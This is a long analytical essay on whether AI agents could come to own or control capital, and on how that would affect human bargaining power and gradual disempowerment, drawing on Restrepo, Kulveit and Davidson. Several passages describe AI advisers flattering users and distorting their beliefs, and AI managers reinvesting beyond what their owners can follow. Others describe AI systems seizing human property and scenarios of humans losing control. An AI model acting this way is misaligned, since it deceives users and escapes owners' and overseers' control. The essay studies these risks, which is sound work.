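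Other critics reject the assumption that humans will own the capital. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi points out that the essay treats charitable trusts, but not AI systems, as growing owners of capital. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with all of it, because the best returns will go to those instructed to seek them. He also doubts that human property rights would survive, since AI systems might respect one another's property while seizing that of humans, as has happened to other groups that kept wealth after losing power.

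An investor who can afford the best AI adviser gets the same advice as an AI agent with the same budget that invests for itself, so the agent has no advantage in returns. The agent may still spend less, but this advantage is small against the very rich. A family that earns 10% and spends 1% of its fortune each year grows its wealth only one point more slowly than an agent that earns the same return and spends nothing. If the agent started with a thousandth of the family's wealth, it would need about 690 years to catch up. Agents might overtake ordinary savers long before they caught up with the richest families.

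In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. He relies on a historical argument from Beren's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, but within 200 years had lost their dominance. Most of the growth was in factories and railways, which industrialists understood better than landowners did. Today's investors face the same difficulty, because an index fund buys established companies and misses most start-ups. Beren expects AI agents to know more about the new industries than their human backers do, and to gain capital that those backers miss.

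Beren argues that even if the original owners lost only 1% of their share in each round of growth, they would eventually lose almost all of it. The arithmetic is right, but their share would take 69 rounds to halve. The quick collapse he describes requires much larger losses. Beren thinks incumbents usually keep less than half of the new value, and if the original owners lost half their share each round, they would have under 1% of it left after seven rounds.

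But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who could legally own the factories they built. If an AI agent builds a factory today, the factory belongs to someone else. Some of the essay's readers also disputed the history, noting that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that most noble families had lost their fortunes.

Another reader pointed out that the comparison with an aristocracy fails if AI systems reliably serve their owners. An aristocracy would not have declined if it had owned most of the capital and employed a matching share of the industrialists, all devoted to making it richer. Beren's argument is strongest where agents are already independent, and he concedes that companies have little direct incentive to build such agents. One reader replied that an agent that can pursue long-term goals is worth more than one that cannot. That is probably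 true, but an agent could pursue such goals without being independent, just as an employee can plan ten years ahead without owning the firm.

### Whether agents would have anything to save

Competition may leave agents with no profits to reinvest, though Trammell and Patel's critics mostly assume they will have some. When copies of an agent serve the same customers, as in the earlier example of two agents sharing $40 a day, prices and profits fall until the weakest sellers close. An agent might avoid this if it had something its rivals could not copy, such as private data or a good reputation. Competition mainly removes the extra profit an agent would need to buy capital. An agent that already owned capital could still earn the ordinary return on it, as any investor does.

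Much of that extra profit may go to the company behind the model. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, separates the competitive return on robots, which anyone can build, from the licence fees that owners of AI technology collect. In the simulation, the licence fees are the surplus that lasts, and countries that import the technology gradually lose ownership of their capital to foreigners. An agent that rents its model is in a similar position to those countries, because it also pays a fee to an outside owner.

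Hardware suppliers may take much of what AI agents earn. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that if physical hardware stays scarce, the share of output that goes to AI software falls towards zero in the long run. The distribution of capital then determines the distribution of income. An agent is software, so to accumulate capital it would have to buy its own machines before rising rents absorbed its profits. An early gift or lucky investment would help.

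Agents may also have no wish to save. A program that translates documents, for example, has no obvious reason to want a share portfolio. Korinek replies that any system that absorbs resources and grows can be described as if it had preferences, whatever it wants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, explain how such systems could spread without intending to. AI systems vary, people and programs copy them, and they compete for computing power. If a few happen to use their resources to copy themselves, they become more common. The formula for wealth also applies here, so a small group of savers outgrows all the other agents.

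However, the same process can favour agents that help people. Copies that share a model or a data centre can all fail at once, and people may then choose to restore those that served them well. In Lo and Zhao's model, a line of AI systems therefore benefits from spending some effort on helping humans, but only if people can tell which systems helped and the systems still depend on people to restore them. These are results from a model, not observations of real agents. At present people decide which systems to fund, and most would rather fund an agent that pays them than one that keeps the money.

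That makes the first premise the weakest. Under today's law, an owner can withdraw what an agent earns, and Fagan's rules would extend the owner's claim to the profits of any agents that agent creates. An owner might still pay a successful agent the kind of salary Arbel and colleagues suggest, though they add that owners have little reason to fund goals that conflict with their own. A rational owner would pay an agent only what was needed to get better work from it. Such payments could still build up over decades if the agent never spent them.

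Owners could also keep legal title to a business but lose track of what it does. Beren expects this to become a bigger problem once AI agents run companies in industries that investors don't understand. An AI manager that worked faster than its owners could follow might reinvest every dollar for decades while the owners' shares rose in value on paper. Humans would still legally own all the capital, but agents would control it in practice without having to own any assets themselves.

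### Who is likelier to end up with the capital

The fortunes AI has produced so far belong to people. Jensen Huang's stake of nearly 4% in the chipmaker Nvidia is worth $175 billion, 50 times its value seven years earlier, according to The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026). Harris (2026), in *We Are Witnessing the Rise of a New Aristocracy*, cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's estimate that 19 households added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years. Even the money in Truth Terminal's wallet legally belonged to its creator or his organisation.

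Concentrated human ownership is therefore more likely than large-scale ownership by AI agents, at least for the next few decades. It could happen without legal changes or independent agents, as long as AI makes capital more valuable and the people who own most of it keep reinvesting. Arbel and colleagues think there is a good chance that the returns from automation will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that replacing labour with AI would also entrench people who already have power, because they would depend less on everyone else.

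For agents to overtake people in capital ownership, all five premises would have to hold for a long time, and the first would have to hold even though owners would have strong reasons to break it. Faster growth would shorten the time needed but would not remove that obstacle. The obstacle would matter less if AI systems became powerful enough to ignore human property claims, because they would then not need to accumulate capital slowly through savings.

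Wealth concentrated among people could also come to be owned by AI agents. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make more use of trusts that stop their heirs from spending the money, and they note that AI agents may be easier to commit to a fixed policy than people are. A founder who distrusted the grandchildren might appoint an AI trustee with instructions to reinvest everything except a small family allowance. The agent would then hold the whole fortune without having earned any of it, and the heirs, though legally the beneficiaries, could not withdraw the capital or dismiss the trustee.

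## What happens to human bargaining power

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you withdrew. Heirs who live on an allowance from an AI trustee may be comfortable, but they have little bargaining power because they cannot threaten to take the family fortune elsewhere.

Most people's bargaining power comes mainly from their work. Some also own capital that businesses want to use, and nearly everyone spends money that firms compete for. Governments need people's taxes, and sometimes their service as soldiers or officials. AI agents could weaken all four sources of bargaining power without owning anything. Owning assets would add little to their effect on wages, but more to their effect on the other three sources.

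### Work that people can refuse to do

A strike puts pressure on an employer because the work stops. If agents can take over the same day, the employer loses very little.

Economists often answer worries about replacement with the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each concentrates on the work where its relative position is strongest. Suppose an agent and a person can do the following in an hour:

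| | Pages translated | Pages proofread |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 60 |
| Person | 2 | 12 |

The agent is ten times as fast as the person at translating but only five times as fast at proofreading, so the person has a comparative advantage in proofreading. Suppose a customer needs 12 pages proofread and as many as possible translated, and the agent and the person each work for an hour. If the agent does the proofreading, it takes 12 minutes and then translates 16 pages in the rest of the hour. The person translates two, for a total of 18. If the person does the proofreading instead, the agent translates 20 pages, so the customer gets two more.

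The person gains from the trade but may not earn enough to live on. An hour of the person's proofreading takes the agent 12 minutes, which costs $2 if the agent's time costs $10 an hour. A customer will not pay a person much more than that. Proofreading still pays the person twice as much as translating, since the agent could translate two pages, a person's output in an hour, for $1. If computers were so scarce that the agent's time cost $200 an hour, the person's hour of proofreading would be worth up to $40. The person's pay therefore depends on the price of computing. As Korinek explains in AEI's *5 quick questions for economist Anton Korinek on AI*, comparative advantage shows that both sides can benefit from an exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough for either to live on.

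The $2 limit applies only if customers consider human and AI work equivalent. Someone who wants a human nanny, or needs a signature that by law must come from a human, may pay far more.

An AI agent that proofreads a document for $2 limits what a human proofreader can charge, whether the agent or its owner keeps the money. An agent with savings might hold out for $3, which would raise that limit, but the customer could then hire an identical agent whose owner accepts $2.

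People might also use agents to negotiate for them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that negotiators often do better if they are less desperate for a deal than the people they represent, and that developers could in theory give an agent any preferences. A worker who needs a job by Friday could send an agent that will walk away from any offer under $25 an hour. But the employer could also send a stubborn agent, and if neither gives way, the worker doesn't get the job.

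### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, works out what this limit on pay would mean for a whole economy. His main assumptions are that developers achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. He defines AGI as the know-how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of computing power, including physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and computers earn what they add to output.

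Restrepo assumes that, with a finite amount of computing, AGI could do even jobs that seem to need a human touch. He argues that an AI therapist could make up for lacking that touch if it were always available, knew the patient perfectly and had the skills of the world's best therapists, though it might use too much computing to be practical.

He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or maintaining infrastructure, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, does not. The number of workers is roughly fixed, so any bottleneck work done only by people would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary jobs to themselves.

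In the long run, someone's hourly wage is at most

A × c,

where A is what a unit of computing power earns and c is the amount needed to replace an hour of that person's most computing-intensive work. In the earlier example, A is $10 an hour and c is 12 minutes, which gives $2. Supplementary jobs that computers leave alone pay less than this limit, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

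Wages stop growing with the economy, while computing power and the income from it continue to grow. If it would take H units of computing power to replace all human workers, and computers supply Q units, labour's share of income is at most

H / (Q + H).

If computers can do 99 times as much work as people, people's share of the total is 1%, and a strike by half of all workers would reduce output by about 0.5%. The title of Restrepo's paper, "We Won't Be Missed", refers to his point that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI hardly anyone would notice.

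People could still be richer than they are now. Restrepo shows that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI, although some workers could lose out. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in an efficient economy their work must be worth at least that much where they are. Even $2 an hour could buy a lot if AI made almost everything very cheap.

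But the zone would need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He adds that the total of wages and rents would still rise, which helps landowners more than renters. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a more pessimistic view from the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2045 and a two-in-three chance that they do before 2125. One of his reasons is that the owners of fixed resources such as land could capture a growing share of output.

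Restrepo's figures also suggest that labour's share would not vanish as soon as AGI arrived. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21. That is equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains, compared with a world population of eight billion. The computer estimate is from 2023, and agents may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, so the real gap is probably smaller.

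Some workers could gain bargaining power before they lose it. If agents did everything at an airline except the final safety inspection, the inspectors could demand very high pay. Restrepo finds that this premium disappears when AI takes over the last task that needed their skill. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek similarly expects AI to be good for wages until automation reaches some threshold, after which wages suddenly collapse.

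### What has happened to pay and hiring so far

Labour's share of US business output was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026.

AI can explain only a small part of this fall. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between about 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline happened before anyone could buy an AI agent. The economist Gregory Daco thinks the recent gains in productivity also predate AI, according to *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

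Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If a worker's output rises from $100 to $110 an hour and their pay rises from $55 to $58, labour's share drops from 55% to less than 53%.

The effects on hiring are also small so far. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers and in some cases had added jobs, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He also saw signs that it was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies will stop hiring for entry-level jobs before laying off more senior employees. But an ordinary hiring slowdown would also hurt people looking for their first job, so the pattern is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

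None of these figures measures the effect of agents that own or control assets. When a company replaces a junior analyst with an agent, the savings go to the company. Even Luna, the closest thing to an AI employer, manages staff who legally work for Andon Labs.

### Capital that owners can withhold

AI weakens labour and makes capital more powerful. Drago and Laine point out that talent is surprisingly hard to buy today, because it is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and the best people often care more about their own projects than about a high salary. A founder with a good idea and no savings can therefore bargain with a rich investor. If the investor could instead run a hundred copies of an excellent AI entrepreneur, the founder would have much less to offer.

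This helps people in proportion to what they own, and most own little. A saver with $5,000 in shares gets nothing by threatening to sell them. Small savers have bargaining power only when they act together, for example through a pension fund that refuses to finance a company unless it changes its behaviour. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns widely. If the public also controlled access to the computers, it would have bargaining power because it could withhold that access.

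AI ownership matters more for people's bargaining power as investors than for wages, because refusing to invest works only if the money is hard to find elsewhere. Suppose a company wants $10 million for a factory and every pension fund insists that it pollute less. An AI-run company with no owners could fund the factory as planned, since it doesn't breathe the air. A human investor on another continent might do the same, so the effect of AI ownership would be small until agents held a large share of capital, which would probably take many decades if it happened at all.

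### Spending that firms compete for

Firms make what they expect to sell. If AI replaces workers but people own the agents, spending moves from workers to owners. Firms might sell fewer cheap meals and more yachts, but they would still compete for human customers. Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually bypass ordinary consumers, as rich people and companies trade land, energy and robots with one another to pursue projects such as colonising Mars.

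If agents controlled the money, spending would shift toward computing, energy and hardware, because agents need these but have no use for food or housing. In the table below, people spend 10% of their income on computing and energy, while agents spend all of theirs.

| Total income | People's income | Agents' income | Spending on computing and energy | Spending on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
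| $100 | $90 | $10 | $19 | $81 |
| $100 | $50 | $50 | $55 | $45 |
| $300 | $150 | $150 | $165 | $135 |

If agents' share of income rises from 10% to 50% while the total stays the same, production of food, housing and other things for people falls by almost half. If total income triples, people can buy more than before, unless agents have driven up the price of land and energy. In either case, people lose influence over suppliers. Their share of spending on computing and energy falls from 47% ($9 of $19) to 9% once agents receive half of all income, so an energy company could lose all its household customers and keep most of its sales.

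Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, observes that economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. This view makes sense when a company buys computers to serve its customers, because the company will stop buying them if the customers leave. The view no longer holds in Korinek's economy of machines, where agents can sell to one another.

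A human owner who reinvested every dollar in data centres would create as much demand for energy as an AI agent that did the same, but the owner could change course or leave the money to children who would rather spend it on houses. For now, human-owned companies account for nearly all AI-related demand for energy and chips. Agents spend far too little through x402 to affect the price of either.

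Consumers could lose some of their influence even if they kept all the money. Hadfield and Koh consider shopping agents that imperfectly understand what their users want. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out in a large market, but if millions of households used an agent that favoured the same marketplace, prices would no longer reflect what people wanted, and sellers would compete to meet the agent's criteria. Hadfield and Koh also cite research in which this kind of error lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off. Shopping agents could also strengthen consumers' bargaining power by making it easy for a million people to boycott the same firm on the same day.

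### Taxes, service and the intelligence curse

Governments have practical reasons to look after people who pay taxes. A country that relies on income tax collects more if its citizens are healthy and educated, so schools and hospitals partly pay for themselves. Drago and Laine argue that AI could remove this incentive, and they call the result the "intelligence curse".

The term "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government funded by oil needs roads to the port, but it gains little revenue from teaching children to read. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to behave similarly. They think the curse could be worse than with oil, because AI does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials a government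 depends on.

The need for soldiers has affected ordinary people's power before. Drago and Laine cite research showing that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large infantry armies, and power became less concentrated. An army of autonomous drones might reverse this, since its commander would need few people to agree to fight.

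They also suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from AI companies rose towards those oil levels, governments would have less financial reason to invest in workers.

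This incentive does not by itself determine how oil states treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine cite political scientists who attribute the generosity of Oman and other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and drones.

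Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and it has since saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth per citizen. Drago and Laine cite research that found other strong democracies also avoided political damage. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AI starts to provide most of their revenue. Another encouraging sign is that democratic governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote.

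In a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, Simon Lermen argues that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways to show what good institutions achieve. He also finds it implausible that AI could become able to do every job yet pose no greater danger than unemployment. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, disputes that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. His objection concerns a different part of the resource curse and does not show that governments invest in people they don't need to tax.

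AI companies may also be harder to tax than Norway's oil fields, because an AI company can put its next data centre in a country with lower taxes. Drago and Laine worry that a government taxing AI heavily to give everyone an income would fall behind its rivals.

The intelligence curse requires AI to do the work, but not to own anything. If people own the companies, the government comes to depend on a few rich taxpayers, who at least want clean air and safe streets for themselves. An ownerless company would need cheap electricity and reliable courts, and might threaten to register elsewhere if it did not get them. But the government could raise its taxes or seize its assets more easily than a billionaire's, because the company has no vote and no citizen would lose a fortune.

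## Gradual disempowerment and the part AI ownership plays in it

A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that no longer need employees, and culture that can be produced without human writers, might similarly come to serve people's interests less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that these changes could add up until humanity permanently loses its influence over the future, even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power.

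The gradual disempowerment argument does not require AI systems to own anything. Its proponents and critics disagree about whether the people who own the AI would lose influence along with everyone else, and AI systems' ownership of assets matters more to that question.

### How the argument works

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that large institutions serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

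AI could remove that influence by taking over what people do. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship.

Competition then rewards organisations that make the switch. A company that waits for a manager to approve each order will lose customers to one that doesn't wait, even if both companies' managers would rather keep people in charge.

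Ideas that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out, but machines might change culture by letting such ideas survive. If a movement persuaded its followers to stop farming, they would soon go hungry, but if machines grew their food, the movement could keep spreading.

When people lose influence in one area, their losses in others can get worse. For example, a company can spend its profits lobbying for rules that raise its profits further. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how burdens shift from one institution to another. People who lose their wages must rely on the state to redistribute income, at the same time as the state comes to depend less on them.

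Finally, people may be unable to coordinate to reverse the process, because any country or company that slowed down alone would fall behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a loss of influence as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI is therefore not enough. A city depends on its water company, for example, but can still replace the managers. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that reversal would be hard, but they do not show that it would be impossible, as the claim of an existential catastrophe requires.

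### Where AI would need title or control

Kulveit and colleagues consider AI systems that "effectively own themselves", an idea they take from the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagined a programmer combining a successful machine investor with a fund run by software, leaving no humans involved. An economy of such funds and automated companies would have "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". Kulveit and colleagues list "restricting AI ownership of assets" among the ways to limit AI influence, alongside human oversight of critical decisions. But they treat AI ownership as one possible development, and their main argument works without it.

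| Step in the argument | What AI would need to hold | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Nothing | This describes how institutions work today |
| AI replaces people's work and decisions | Nothing for most work; practical control of some money for management | A person can own the agent and collect what it earns |
| Competition rewards the replacement | Nothing | An owner can compete by letting agents run the business |
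| Losses in the economy, culture and state reinforce one another | Nothing | Human-owned companies can lobby and produce culture |
| Most people cannot reverse the process | Nothing | A few human owners and officials could block them |
| Nobody can reverse it, including the owners | Practical control | Owners could still give orders but could not make them effective |

No step in gradual disempowerment requires AI agents to hold legal title to assets, but title would make the damage harder to undo. If an agent controls a company that a person owns, the owner can ask a court to help dismiss the agent and recover the assets. If the company has no owner, the same court would protect its assets from anyone who tried to take them, at least until legislators changed the law.

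Competition also gives people little reason to give up ownership of their assets. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, that an owner who wants to compete as hard as possible can let agents earn money without any oversight and still own all of it. Alexander suggests that removing the humans has one advantage, since no owner takes a share of the profit. A company with $500,000 of sales and $50,000 of profit could lower its prices by 10% if it had no owner to pay. But an owner who left the money in the company could do the same. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on people to give up decisions than to give up ownership.

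### One firm, from bookkeeping to politics

Suppose Ana owns a bookkeeping firm and replaces her staff with AI agents. The firm charges $200 a month while its rivals charge $300, takes many of their clients and spends its profits on more computing. Its agents buy tax data and document checks from other companies' agents. When legislators propose requiring a licensed human to sign every set of accounts, the agents recommend hiring a lobbyist to oppose the bill, and Ana agrees because the rule would raise her costs. Ten years later, banks and tax offices use agents too, and the records they exchange are too complicated for Ana to follow.

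| Step | Status | Evidence | What would change if nobody owned the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents replace staff | Observed | AI has displaced some workers, though relatively few | Nothing |
| The firm undercuts its rivals | Plausible | Agents are cheap, but no published test shows an AI-run business covering its full costs | It could cut prices by whatever Ana would have taken out |
| It reinvests its profits | Plausible | Human-run companies do so, but AI-run ones have had little profit to reinvest | Nobody could demand a dividend |
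| It buys from other agents | Observed on a tiny scale | One count puts all payments between agents at about $1.0 million | Nothing |
| It lobbies | Plausible | Human-run companies lobby routinely | No owner would have to live under the resulting law |
| Ana can no longer judge what it does | Plausible | Many shareholders already know little about the companies they own | There would be no owner to lose track |
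| People together cannot restore human control | Speculative | Nobody has observed anything like it | Courts would protect the firm's assets until the law changed |

AI bookkeeping alone could not disempower anyone, because Ana's clients could go back to paying $300 for a human if her firm behaved badly. The danger comes if AI also replaces people in banking, policing and the courts, and if the people who knew how to do the work retire without training successors. For this reason, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that organisations keep the expertise they would need to restore human decision-making and test whether they could do it.

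### Is competition as strong as the argument assumes?

Views of the overall risk vary widely. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers make AI systems obey their users. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Gradual disempowerment*, considers the risk potentially very important but notes disagreement about how serious it is. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

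Part of this disagreement is about competition. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models why firms might automate more than is good for them as a group. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then buys less, which costs the ten firms $40,000 in total, or $4,000 each. The firm that automates gains $26,000, so it has a reason to automate even though the ten firms together lose $10,000. In the basic version of the model, firms' owners spend nothing on these products. Real owners would spend some of the money saved by automating, and whatever they spent at these firms would reduce the loss.

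Firms may also stop checking what their agents do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that using AI without verifying its work becomes profitable for each firm, and that having one AI system check another creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots.

The change might not stay gradual. In the *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) model, firms that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share. But in an industry that has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only firms at once. Workers and governments would then have much less time to respond.

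Davidson replies that the decisive competition would be between a handful of governments and AI companies, which could coordinate. Governments can regulate companies, few states lead in AI, and these states deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish each other for breaking an agreement. He also finds it hard to see why the leaders of these states and companies would compete so fiercely that they lost their own power.

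Rulers might accept such a loss if it came late enough, preferring a lifetime of wealth followed by AI control to an agreement that lets a rival get ahead now. Two rulers who want an agreement may also fail to settle how to divide its benefits. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions could remove people even without a rival, because human deliberation looks slow and expensive compared with an algorithm.

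Davidson's reply works best for the last stage, when a few powerful people would be about to lose everything and so have good reason to cooperate. It works less well for the early stages, because thousands of firms like Ana's would replace their staff long before any head of state felt threatened, and no one would ask the firms to coordinate.

### Shareholders who can vote and sell

Davidson argues that even if people no longer earned wages, human owners would still receive income from capital, while competition might leave AI systems with little to save. People would then remain far richer than any AI. Because they would control most of the money, they would also decide which culture sells.

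This objection is strong against the claim that everyone would become poor, but weaker as an argument that everyone would keep their influence, since most people own few shares. Selling shares mainly protects the seller, because the company carries on as before under a different owner. AI-made culture could also shape what buyers want.

People can also keep a legal right to decide after they stop making the decisions. The British government acts in the king's name, but he does not choose its policies. Shareholders who vote as their AI adviser recommends could end up in a similar position. However, English kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament fought Charles I in a civil war and executed him, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. The history therefore supports the claim that people can keep formal power without real control, but not the claim that they fail to notice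 the loss.

### Loyal AI advisers

Davidson also argues that good advice could prevent disempowerment. If developers solved alignment, people could ask a truthful AI system whether their choices were leading to disaster. He thinks it could even be a mistake to keep decisions away from a system that was wiser and better motivated than any human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. A patient, for instance, decides whether to have an operation without guiding the surgeon's hands. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend AI delegates that represent people's interests.

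A loyal adviser may still harm people who are not its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simulated worlds where an AI assistant helped one person while another was nearby. The bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds when a capable assistant tried to infer its user's goal and help achieve it, and in 27% when it tried to increase its user's range of options. The worlds were small and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real advisers, but the gap between them suggests that an assistant's objective greatly affects the risk to bystanders.

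People may also prefer an adviser that flatters them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Some users asked the AI to write every message in a romantic relationship and apparently sent the texts unchanged. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

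Davidson's own attempt to strengthen the case for gradual disempowerment relies on this kind of preference. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones competing for customers. Many customers choose systems that play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more freedom. People who want the truth can still get it, but they use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of resources shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected.

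He also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for long. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI systems serve people imperfectly but do not plot against them. During that period, though, millions of very capable systems would be working on alignment. If they were reliable enough to make progress, each improvement would help produce the next. AI could still remain misaligned even if the research succeeded, because a company that knows how to build a truthful adviser may earn more by selling a flattering one.

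### Redistribution and resistance

Davidson thinks that if AI systems earned large incomes, governments could easily tax more than half of that money and give it to people. That could keep everyone comfortable, but it would make them more dependent on the state. People living on government payments would have nothing to fall back on if the payments stopped, whereas someone who loses their savings today can still earn wages.

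Irwin and colleagues therefore want governments to pass a token tax early, while they still need their citizens. Voters have more influence over a tax passed now than over one they request after losing their bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues cite Oman as a country whose oil wealth left most citizens in abject poverty. Oman is a poor example because child deaths fell so far there, but the argument about timing does not depend on it.

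In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a sociological objection to Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that they describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society in their account slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In past technological change, people organised, fought over the new technology and sometimes redirected it. Jedlička expects conflict to begin well before AI reaches its full abilities, because people react to what they think is coming. He calls a sudden social upheaval of this kind a "social singularity".

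Some opposition has already begun. Four American states banned AI personhood before any AI system had it. But those laws don't affect Ana's firm, because she owns it and her business doesn't need AI to be a person. Jedlička also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds, so those that resist could come under pressure from those that don't. The critique gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict.

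### What Arbel and colleagues say about AI oligarchy

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that their A-corps, AI-managed companies with human owners, would speed up disempowerment by accumulating resources. They reply that automation will produce enormous returns with or without A-corps, and that without them those returns may go to a few technology companies. A government can find and tax the assets of a registered A-corp, and could give the money to people who lose their jobs or to everyone.

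Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to deal with losses that money can't repair. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built a record of trustworthy behaviour. They could also make developers vary how they train their models, so that AI systems did not all end up with the same goals. Arbel and colleagues add that many A-corps would profit from trade and legal order, so they would have a reason to stop any that turned against the system.

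This is a reasonable answer on inequality, although redistribution would still need a government willing to do it. The political answer assumes that people will keep an effective vote, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. A-corps that could unite against a rogue company could also unite against a tax on their assets. The limit on size is the most useful of these proposals because voters could adopt it now, while AI-run companies are small. It would also interrupt the scenario early, by stopping a firm like Ana's from gaining political influence through reinvestment before anyone knew how it behaved.

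### Measuring a slow loss of influence

Davidson argues that people could respond to a gradual problem as it developed, with better evidence and better AI than they have today. To do so, they would have to notice the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as labour's share of income and the share of popular culture that AI produces. But labour's share would not show whether AI owned anything, because profits count as capital income whether a human owner receives them or an ownerless company keeps them.

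Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe risks to individuals became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated, though the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. They stress that the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe is more permanent and structural. A person could get honest, useful answers from an AI system every day and still have no influence over the economy.

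*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula for the harm that relying on an AI adviser does to one person:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now expect to achieve.

Both amounts are measured against the person's original goals, because otherwise an adviser that changed what people wanted could appear to have made them better off. If someone could have reached 100 points alone but can expect only 80 after years of following advice, their disempowerment is 20. A helpful adviser lowers the disempowerment score.

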